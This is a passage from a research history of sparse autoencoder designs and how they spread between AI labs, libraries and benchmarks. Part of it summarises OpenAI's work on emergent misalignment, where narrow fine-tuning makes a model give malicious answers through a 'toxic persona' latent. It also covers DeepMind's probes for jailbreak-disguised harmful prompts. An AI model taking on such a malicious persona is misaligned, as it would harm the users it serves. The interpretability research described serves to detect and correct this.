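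They compared this with an ordinary SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge, preferred the turn-averaged latents as a description of the whole turn 77% of the time. Using only the latents, it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time with turn-averaged latents and 95% with ordinary ones, which often capture specific phrases. The change concerns what the SAE reads, and the fellows' summary does not specify the activation function or the loss, so it is unclear from the summary whether Anthropic still trains with the January 2025 recipe.

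### OpenAI stays with TopK

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used an SAE to study why a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as giving wrong advice about car maintenance, sometimes gives malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained a TopK SAE with k = 64 and 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model.

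They took the recipe almost directly from the June 2024 paper by Gao and colleagues, with the same AuxK settings. Their dictionary was about an eighth the size of the one in OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE, but they trained it on 136 billion tokens, more than three times as many. OpenAI had run out of compute before the GPT-4 SAE stopped improving, so the smaller dictionary and extra training look like a response, though the researchers did not say so.

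They used the SAE to compare the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice:

1. Run both models on 44 test questions and rank the latents by how much their average activation rose.
2. Take the top 1,000 latents and, for each one, add its direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model starts giving malicious answers.
3. Keep the latents with the strongest effect, check that subtracting their directions makes the fine-tuned models behave better, and then read the text that activates them.

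Ten latents remained, and the strongest responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. The team called it the "toxic persona" latent. Although the SAE was trained only on the base model's activations, its latents were useful on chat models and their fine-tuned versions. In a follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, the researchers used the same SAE to examine the latents whose activity had fallen most, and found several related to helpful assistant characters.

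In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, replaced the ranking in the first step. A latent whose activity changes a lot need not cause the behaviour, so they estimated each latent's effect on a particular answer instead:

δ = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at one token, ā is the average activation vector over many prompts, d is the latent's direction, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on that answer with respect to the activations. The score is high when the direction is unusually active and strengthening it would make the answer more likely. The researchers subtracted the score for a good answer from the score for a bad answer to the same prompt. The 100 latents selected this way included more that could steer the model towards or away from misbehaviour than the 100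 selected by change in activity.

The two researchers wrote that they typically use an SAE with 2 million latents, and they cited Gao and colleagues, but they did not name the activation function. They most likely used TopK. The choice matters less than usual here because they ignored the encoder and the activation function "for simplicity" and measured the activation vector along each decoder direction. A new design would therefore help their method only if it learned better directions. Since the newer designs seem to improve mainly how latents are selected, OpenAI had little reason to switch for this purpose.

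### Google DeepMind gives SAE research a lower priority

Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in its first progress update, in 2024, that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study how they work. A year later, it made SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan, Nanda and colleagues explained the decision on 26 March 2025 in *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Rajamanoharan had invented both of the lab's SAE designs.

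The team had asked whether SAEs could outperform existing methods at a useful task. It chose to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks, phrasings meant to get around a model's safety training. It compared SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activation vectors. The team expected the probe to do better on familiar kinds of prompt, but hoped that a classifier using only a few SAE latents would do better on new jailbreaks because it would be less able to learn accidental patterns.

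Instead, the linear probe generalized better than the classifiers that used SAE latents. The researchers trained on 4,046 examples, using activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, and tested on 3,850 examples from different sources and with different jailbreaks. They scored each classifier by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one latent could not fit the training data. With about 20 latents, it fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

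The team also tested whether its SAEs were causing the gap. It had trained the Gemma Scope SAEs on ordinary text, so it fine-tuned them on chat conversations, which closed about half the gap. It then trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On unfamiliar prompts, these probes scored lower than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.048 with the released SAEs and 0.039 with the fine-tuned ones. The reconstructions lacked some of the information needed for the task, so no choice of latents could have recovered it.

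SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and similar clues before running the comparison, and the removal helped the linear probes too. They acknowledged the result therefore understates the value of SAEs, but thought they could have found the clues in other ways.

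Smith and colleagues wrote that this experiment would not have been enough to change their plans. They also cited other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering model behaviour, and a broad study of classification tasks. That study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simpler methods could match SAEs even at spotting accidental patterns and poor data. A companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warns that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well SAEs do on tasks people care about. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-authored the study, so it is not independent of Google DeepMind's own findings.

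The team concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability and that the field was probably investing too much in them. It moved to other topics, such as comparing models before and after fine-tuning, but kept SAEs as a tool. It advised those who continued to put less effort into improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, the main advantage claimed for the gated, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK designs. It considered Matryoshka training an encouraging exception, because a small change to the loss substantially reduced absorption, a known fault. Nanda had helped develop that method, but the absorption results support the judgement.

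Several readers thought it was the wrong test. One argued that a probe trained on labelled examples of a concept is close to the ideal tool for finding that concept, while SAEs are attractive because they might find the model's own concepts, which may differ from ours. He suggested testing whether SAEs can predict what the model will do next. A researcher who had helped develop SHIFT, a method for removing misleading cues with SAE latents, argued that rough interpretability can already be valuable. He thought SAEs were most useful when nobody has data that isolates the behaviour, and so nobody can train a probe. The team's experiment did not test that case, because the team had good labels.

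In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered what they called a partial rebuttal of AxBench, the benchmark on which SAEs had steered models worse than simple methods. Their rebuttal does not affect the negative results on probing.

### Gemma Scope 2

Nine months after this announcement, the same lab released its largest set of SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the public announcement of 19 December, puts the data stored for the project at about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and the total number of trained parameters at over one trillion. The set covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and every layer of each. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the technical paper, described a recipe with parts from most of the groups in this history:

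| Part | Where it came from | Where the team used it |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with trained thresholds | Google DeepMind, July 2024 | All released models |
| Quadratic L0 penalty | Google DeepMind, July 2024, rescaled | Main sparsity penalty |
| Frequency penalty | Google DeepMind, March 2025, modified | Second sparsity penalty |
| Matryoshka loss | Nabeshima, Bussmann and colleagues, December 2024 | SAEs |
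| End-to-end fine-tuning | Braun and colleagues, May 2024; Karvonen, March 2025 | A select few models |
| Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders | Anthropic, 2024 | Models that span several layers |
| Sparse kernels | OpenAI, June 2024 | Models that span several layers |

The quadratic L0 penalty pulls the number of active latents towards a target T:

λ (2/T)(‖f‖₀ − T)²

The July 2024 version of the penalty was λ(‖f‖₀/T − 1)², where T is the target L0. Its slope at twice the target is 2λ/T, which is 0.2λ for a target of 10 but only 0.02λ for a target of 100. The new version has a slope of 4λ at twice any target, so one value of λ can serve for all the project's targets, which range from 10 to 150. McDougall and colleagues wrote that the new penalty's scale at this point roughly matches that of the ordinary L0 penalty, although its slope is four times the ordinary penalty's slope of λ.

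Smith and colleagues had described the idea behind the frequency penalty in their March post. An L0 penalty depends only on the average number of active latents, so it is indifferent to whether a few latents fire constantly and the rest hardly ever. Their remedy adds a term for the square of each latent's firing rate p:

λ Σ pᵢ(1 + pᵢ/ω)

Here ω sets the firing rate at which the extra term becomes important. Two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens have a total L0 penalty of 0.2λ, as do two that fire on 19% and 1%. With ω = 0.1, the new penalty is 0.4λ for the first pair and 0.56λ for the second.

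In tests on Gemma 2 9B, this largely removed latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and made reconstruction slightly worse. Smith and colleagues were not sure it was an improvement. Frequent latents might represent something real that nobody understands yet, and the penalty might just split each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret. When a commenter raised a similar objection, a team member agreed that the objection was quite plausible. At low L0, their gated SAEs had the best interpretability scores of the kinds they tested. For Gemma Scope 2, the team nevertheless added a penalty on frequent latents to the quadratic one, and an aggressive setting eliminated all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. The paper does not settle whether the penalty splits latents.

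The team fine-tuned a few models end to end with this objective:

L = (‖x − x̂‖² + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

With β = 1, this is Karvonen's formula, in which the scaling factor α makes the two errors count equally. β sets how much the error in the language model's predictions counts, and with β = 3 that error makes up three quarters of the total. This brought Apollo's idea into a large release, in the low-compute form that Karvonen had proposed.

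#### Models that span several layers

When a concept persists through many layers of a language model, separate SAEs learn it again at each layer. Crosscoders, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, can learn one dictionary for several layers of a model or for two models. In Google DeepMind's version, each latent reads from a single layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones, so it can't use information from later layers. Cross-layer transcoders, also from Anthropic, do the same for MLP outputs. Google DeepMind trained crosscoders on four layers of every model, and cross-layer transcoders on all layers of the two smallest.

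These models take a lot of computing resources because each layer needs a decoder for every other layer it writes to, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of weights. The team spread the weights over many devices and adapted the sparse kernels that Leo Gao wrote for OpenAI, which skip the zeros. It also started each multi-layer model from finished single-layer SAEs, taking the first part of each dictionary because Matryoshka training puts the most general latents there. Joining these parts together produced many copies of the same concept, so the team went through the layers in order and, for each latent it chose, removed the most similar latent in every later layer.

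Researchers can explain a model's prediction by drawing a graph of the latents that contributed to it. McDougall and colleagues confirmed Anthropic's claim that cross-layer transcoders need fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for the same share of the influence. They also found that adding a linear path from input to output improved both kinds of transcoder.

#### Missing references and two accounts of BatchTopK

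The technical paper uses Matryoshka training but cites no one for it, and its reference list omits both the Matryoshka paper and the BatchTopK paper. Nanda co-wrote all three papers, so the team knew the work. The omissions were most likely careless, since two other entries in the list contain stray software markup and one has no date. Anyone tracing the spread of these designs through citations would miss the largest use of Matryoshka SAEs recorded in this report.

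The paper also gives two accounts of how the team used BatchTopK. In an appendix, the researchers first write that they experimented with it but released only JumpReLU SAEs. They later write that they typically train multi-layer SAEs and transcoders with BatchTopK and then convert them to JumpReLU form. Both can be true if "JumpReLU" describes the released files rather than the training method. However, Google DeepMind's post for other researchers, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, states that all the models are JumpReLU and that the team trained them with the quadratic and frequency penalties, which BatchTopK does not need.

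The paper's description of the hardware suggests that the team made some real use of BatchTopK. The team says that sparse kernels made the multi-layer models feasible to train, but that extending the kernels to JumpReLU brought no benefit at its scale. The kernels need to know in advance how many latents will be active, and BatchTopK guarantees this number while JumpReLU lets it vary. If both of the team's statements are true, it must have trained at least some of the multi-layer models with BatchTopK. It certainly tested the design and probably used it, but the paper is too inconsistent to be sure.

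#### What the team expected from Matryoshka training

According to the public announcement, Matryoshka training helps SAEs detect more useful concepts and resolves certain flaws found in the first Gemma Scope. The technical paper gives less evidence for these claims. McDougall and colleagues showed that early latents fire more often than late ones, as expected from the nested loss, but they did not report absorption scores. They also listed as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting.

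The list of open problems reflects the team's changed views. McDougall and colleagues were interested in tracing computations through whole models and debugging strange behaviour, but "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures". They also asked for practical tasks on which researchers could compare SAEs with simple baselines. Tests of this kind had led the lab to cut back its SAE work in March.

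## Shared researchers, open code and common benchmarks

Citations miss some of the ways a design can spread, as the gaps in the Gemma Scope 2 paper's reference list show. A researcher may work with two groups, a code library may already include the design, or a common set of tests may show an advantage that doesn't appear on the usual curve of fidelity against L0. Organisations seldom say that any of these led them to adopt a design, so most of the evidence is names and dates.

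### Neel Nanda and the MATS projects

Nanda, of Google DeepMind, co-wrote four of the design papers in this history, as well as both Gemma Scope papers and a benchmark.

| Work | Date | Affiliation printed for Nanda | Affiliations of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated SAEs | April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| JumpReLU SAEs | July 2024 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
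| BatchTopK | December 2024 | None | Independent, Durham University |
| *SAEBench* | March 2025 | None | Independent, Decode Research, Anthropic and others |
| Matryoshka SAEs | March 2025 | None | None |
| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | Google | Google |

The papers that list no affiliation for Nanda are the ones he wrote with outside researchers, mostly through MATS. *SAEBench* was a MATS project, like BatchTopK, and Karvonen, Rager and their co-authors built it with a grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

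The two projects had many people in common. In the BatchTopK paper, Bussmann and colleagues thanked Adam Karvonen, Can Rager, Joseph Bloom and Curt Tigges for discussions. All four later co-wrote the benchmark paper, which thanks Bussmann and Leask. Both papers also thank Javier Ferrando and Oscar Obeso, who had tested Gemma Scope for Google DeepMind before its release. Apollo's Lee Sharkey, who had the idea for end-to-end training, wrote a 2024 post with Bussmann, Leask, Bloom, Nanda and Michael Pearce about training a second SAE on the directions of the first.

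People who talk this often can learn about a design well before it appears in a paper. But the acknowledgements show only that they talked, and neither team credits a conversation for its choice of design.

### Researchers who moved between groups

Hoagy Cunningham was first author of the outside SAE paper of September 2023. By August 2024 he was writing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* with Jack Lindsey and Tom Conerly about ways to evaluate SAEs. He may also have worked on the company's June replication of gated and TopK SAEs, but the evidence is weak. *Enterprise AI Analysis of Circuits Updates June 2024*, a marketing page for business readers, lists him and Conerly as coauthors of that month's update without linking them to any particular part.

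Anthropic said it ran the replication because several recent papers had pointed to large gains, which the team wanted to check. It particularly wanted to know whether TopK made latents harder to interpret, because in its view OpenAI had not compared TopK with standard SAEs on this point. This is one of the few cases in which a lab names what prompted it to test a rival's design, and Anthropic cited published papers rather than a personal connection.

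Karvonen connects more of the later designs than anyone else outside the labs. In March 2025 he co-wrote the joint Matryoshka paper, wrote the paper on short end-to-end fine-tuning alone, and co-led the benchmark with Rager. The fine-tuning and benchmark papers both list him as independent. He had also written dictionary_learning, an open library for training SAEs, with Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller. Marks was at Anthropic by March 2025.

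Three of Karvonen's co-authors on the benchmark, Callum McDougall, Arthur Conmy and Nanda, were among the six people who wrote the Gemma Scope 2 technical paper. McDougall and Karvonen had together written the benchmark's test of automated interpretability. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training and, for a few models, a fine-tune of the kind Karvonen had proposed. These methods could plausibly have spread through personal contact, but that is an inference. Google DeepMind said it used Matryoshka training because of its documented effect on feature absorption.

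Personal contact did not always lead to adoption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* thanks Leo Gao of OpenAI and Adly Templeton of Anthropic, among others, for feedback and support, so people at both companies probably knew the method well. OpenAI's researchers still used ordinary TopK in their 2025 study of emergent misalignment.

### Is a design with a lab co-author an outside design?

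One could argue that BatchTopK is effectively a Google DeepMind design. Karvonen and his co-authors credit the original July 2024 forum post to Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, so a Google DeepMind employee, Nanda, was involved from the start. The post appeared on the same day as the JumpReLU paper and already explained how to convert one design into the other. Nanda had co-written that paper, so he knew its contents in advance. There is no evidence that he passed them on, but the two ideas can't be treated as independent discoveries.

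The argument for calling this work outside research is based on who did it and who paid for it. AI Safety Support funded Bussmann and Leask, and it also funded the joint Matryoshka paper with Lightspeed Grants. Karvonen had a compute grant from Lambda, a cloud-computing company. The experiments used small models that anyone can download. According to the benchmark paper, which has the most detailed statement of contributions, Karvonen and Rager led the project, trained the SAEs and wrote most of the draft, while Nanda and Marks helped design the tests and supervised.

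The case for an outside origin is stronger for Matryoshka training than for BatchTopK, because Noa Nabeshima published it a week before the version that Nanda co-wrote. But one of Google DeepMind's own researchers had helped develop the method before the lab used it a year later, so this is weak evidence that a lab will adopt an outsider's idea on its merits. Goodfire's use of BatchTopK is better evidence of spread, since no one from Goodfire was an author of the BatchTopK post or paper.

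Programmes run by the labs make it harder still to label a design as lab or outside work. The turn-averaged SAE came from Anthropic's fellows programme, and Anthropic published it in its own update. If the three fellows had done the same work in MATS with an Anthropic mentor and listed no affiliation, most readers would call it an outside design.

### What the code libraries carried

Several inventors released their own code. OpenAI published a repository with its GPT-2 SAEs, Apollo released a library for end-to-end training, and Bussmann released the code for BatchTopK. Google DeepMind later added a notebook that teaches JumpReLU training in JAX and PyTorch. Shared libraries also let researchers switch between designs without rewriting an experiment.

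EleutherAI's library, sparsify, has the clearest connection to a particular paper. Its developers say it roughly follows the recipe in OpenAI's paper by Gao and colleagues. The library computes the language model's activations as it needs them, whereas Google DeepMind stored them on disk for Gemma Scope. This saves disk space, but each new run with different settings has to compute the activations again.

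The dictionary_learning library covered the widest range of SAE designs. By March 2025 Karvonen and Rager had adapted its code to train ReLU, gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs for their benchmark. They also trained P-annealing SAEs, which start with an L1 penalty and gradually make it behave more like L0. The adapted code therefore included gated SAEs within 11 months of their publication and Matryoshka SAEs within three months. The joint Matryoshka paper refers readers to the dictionary_learning version for the code behind its experiments, so the library was part of that design's original release.

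*SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024) is a library for training SAEs and for loading ones that other people have trained. Version 3.14.0 added the Gemma Scope SAEs, according to *Sae-lens*, a copy of the library's release notes published by the security company Safety. Researchers could then use the library to study JumpReLU latents, whether or not it could train a JumpReLU SAE. The same notes list tests of gated and JumpReLU SAEs in version 4.0.7. Both versions came out before 26 April 2025, the date piwheels' *sae-lens* gives for the first trial release of version 6.

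SAELens's maintainers also adopted smaller ideas. According to Safety, they added the activation rescaling method from Anthropic's February 2024 update to load a set of SAEs for the Mistral model. The release notes name the update. They also wrote code to read SAEs trained with dictionary_learning.

Matryoshka training seems to have reached SAELens later. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* presents SAEs trained on 750 million tokens with a modified copy of SAELens, which suggests that the standard version did not yet support Matryoshka training. The post credits the original Matryoshka work for the design and for using BatchTopK. Its smallest nested dictionary has only 128 latents, fewer than the number of entries in the model's activation vector, so that researchers can see which concepts an SAE learns first. SAELens had its own version by October 2025, ten months after the first Matryoshka posts,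 and its maintainers changed it that month to match the one in dictionary_learning.

The labs also came to rely on these outside tools. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the download page for one set of Gemma 3 SAEs, gives instructions for loading them with SAELens. Neuronpedia had hosted Google's Gemma Scope demo since 2024, and in May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Anthropic (Neuronpedia, 2026).

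According to *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, dictionary_learning and SAELens both included Google DeepMind's version of JumpReLU, but most people who trained SAEs chose BatchTopK because it was much easier to train. The post describes JumpReLU runs that needed about two billion tokens. For roughly the first billion, L0 hardly fell and raising the penalty seemed to have no effect, so a researcher watching the run would think it was broken. This account is based on one person's experience.

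### SAEBench

Anthropic ended its June 2024 replication with a request for better ways to judge SAEs. In the same update, it recommended the RAVEL test and said it was most excited about using the test on methods that learn without labels. Karvonen and Rager's team included RAVEL among the eight measures in its benchmark, which first appeared in December 2024. Only the timing connects this choice to Anthropic's recommendation, and the team cites the original RAVEL paper.

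*SAEBench* was designed to run every test on an SAE from one script within one or two hours. It trained more than 200 SAEs on two models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The table lists the eight measures and shows whether Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents scored best on each for Gemma 2 2B at typical sparsity, an L0 of 40 to 200.

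| Measure | What a good score means | Matryoshka best? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The language model predicts text well from the SAE's copy | No |
| Automated interpretability | A language model can tell from a description when a latent fires | No |
| Sparse probing | One or a few latents identify a known concept | Yes |
| Feature absorption | General latents have few gaps | Yes |
| RAVEL | One fact can change without changing related facts | Yes |
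| Spurious correlation removal | Switching off a few latents removes a misleading cue | Yes |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Switching off one class's latents leaves other classes alone | Yes |
| Unlearning | The model loses one kind of knowledge and keeps the rest | No |

The unlearning test selects latents that fire more on biology texts than on Wikipedia articles and sets them to negative values whenever they fire. With a good SAE, this makes the model worse at questions about hazardous biology without harming its answers on other subjects. The result depends on how much the model knew beforehand, and Gemma 2 2B did well enough on only one of the available question sets.

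The old and new ways of judging an SAE gave different rankings. Matryoshka SAEs came first on five measures but fifth of seven on loss recovered at an L0 below 100, ahead of only P-annealing and ReLU SAEs. BatchTopK led on that measure, and a researcher using it alone would have rejected Matryoshka training. P-annealing beat gated SAEs on absorption but lost to them on loss recovered. The team concluded that a good curve of fidelity against L0 is necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

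Larger dictionaries generally improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design, but only Matryoshka SAEs still did well on absorption and the removal of misleading cues at larger sizes. The other designs might have become worse at removing cues because switching off a fixed number of latents changes a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and his co-authors tested this by varying the number of latents they switched off, and the pattern remained.

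The ranking is tentative for several reasons. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage at removing misleading cues. The team suggested that a small model represents concepts such as professions less clearly, which leaves less for the test to measure. Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others, and ReLU SAEs did best at identifying a concept with a single latent. The benchmark did not include end-to-end SAEs. Each training run used 500 million tokens, a quarter of what the post on JumpReLU training recommends, so JumpReLU may have ranked too low.

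#### How far it changed what researchers looked for

Other researchers began using the benchmark, and by May 2026 Chanin called it the standard test suite in practice. It is harder to tell how much it influenced the choice of designs, because many of its first users had also built it. Karvonen used it to check his own fine-tuning method, and he and Nanda used it for their Matryoshka paper, published the same month. Google DeepMind said it used Matryoshka training to reduce absorption, which the benchmark measures, but Nabeshima and Bussmann's group had each reported less absorption in December 2024. The lab based its decision to put less effort into SAE research on its own experiments and other groups' negative results.

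The overlap also raises a fairness problem, since Nanda and Karvonen helped design the tests on which their own method did best. They probably did not design the tests to suit it. Karvonen, Rager, Marks and Nanda published the two concept-removal tests in November 2024, before the first Matryoshka post, and the absorption test came from work by Chanin, Bloom and others who had no part in the Matryoshka papers. Still, the choice of measures mattered, because five of the eight tested whether concepts stay separate or whole, and a method built to keep general concepts whole was likely to do well on those.

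Repeated runs had exposed problems with the concept-removal tests, and Chanin, who helped write the absorption test, used the same method to check other scores. With a single run of each SAE, a difference can be reliably detected only if it is at least about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the repeated scores. For sparse probing with one latent, the standard deviation was 0.009 and the threshold 0.035, so scores of 0.74 and 0.72 would not show which SAE was better. A newer version of the test, based on the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and has a threshold of 0.004.

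Only 7 of 34 measures distinguished Chanin's four Matryoshka versions, and four of those were measures of reconstruction. Reconstruction error also separated SAEs more clearly and steadily during training than any other measure. Researchers therefore still have a practical reason to look at reconstruction when testing whether a small change helped, even though the benchmark's own results show that it can rank designs in the wrong order for the tasks they care about.
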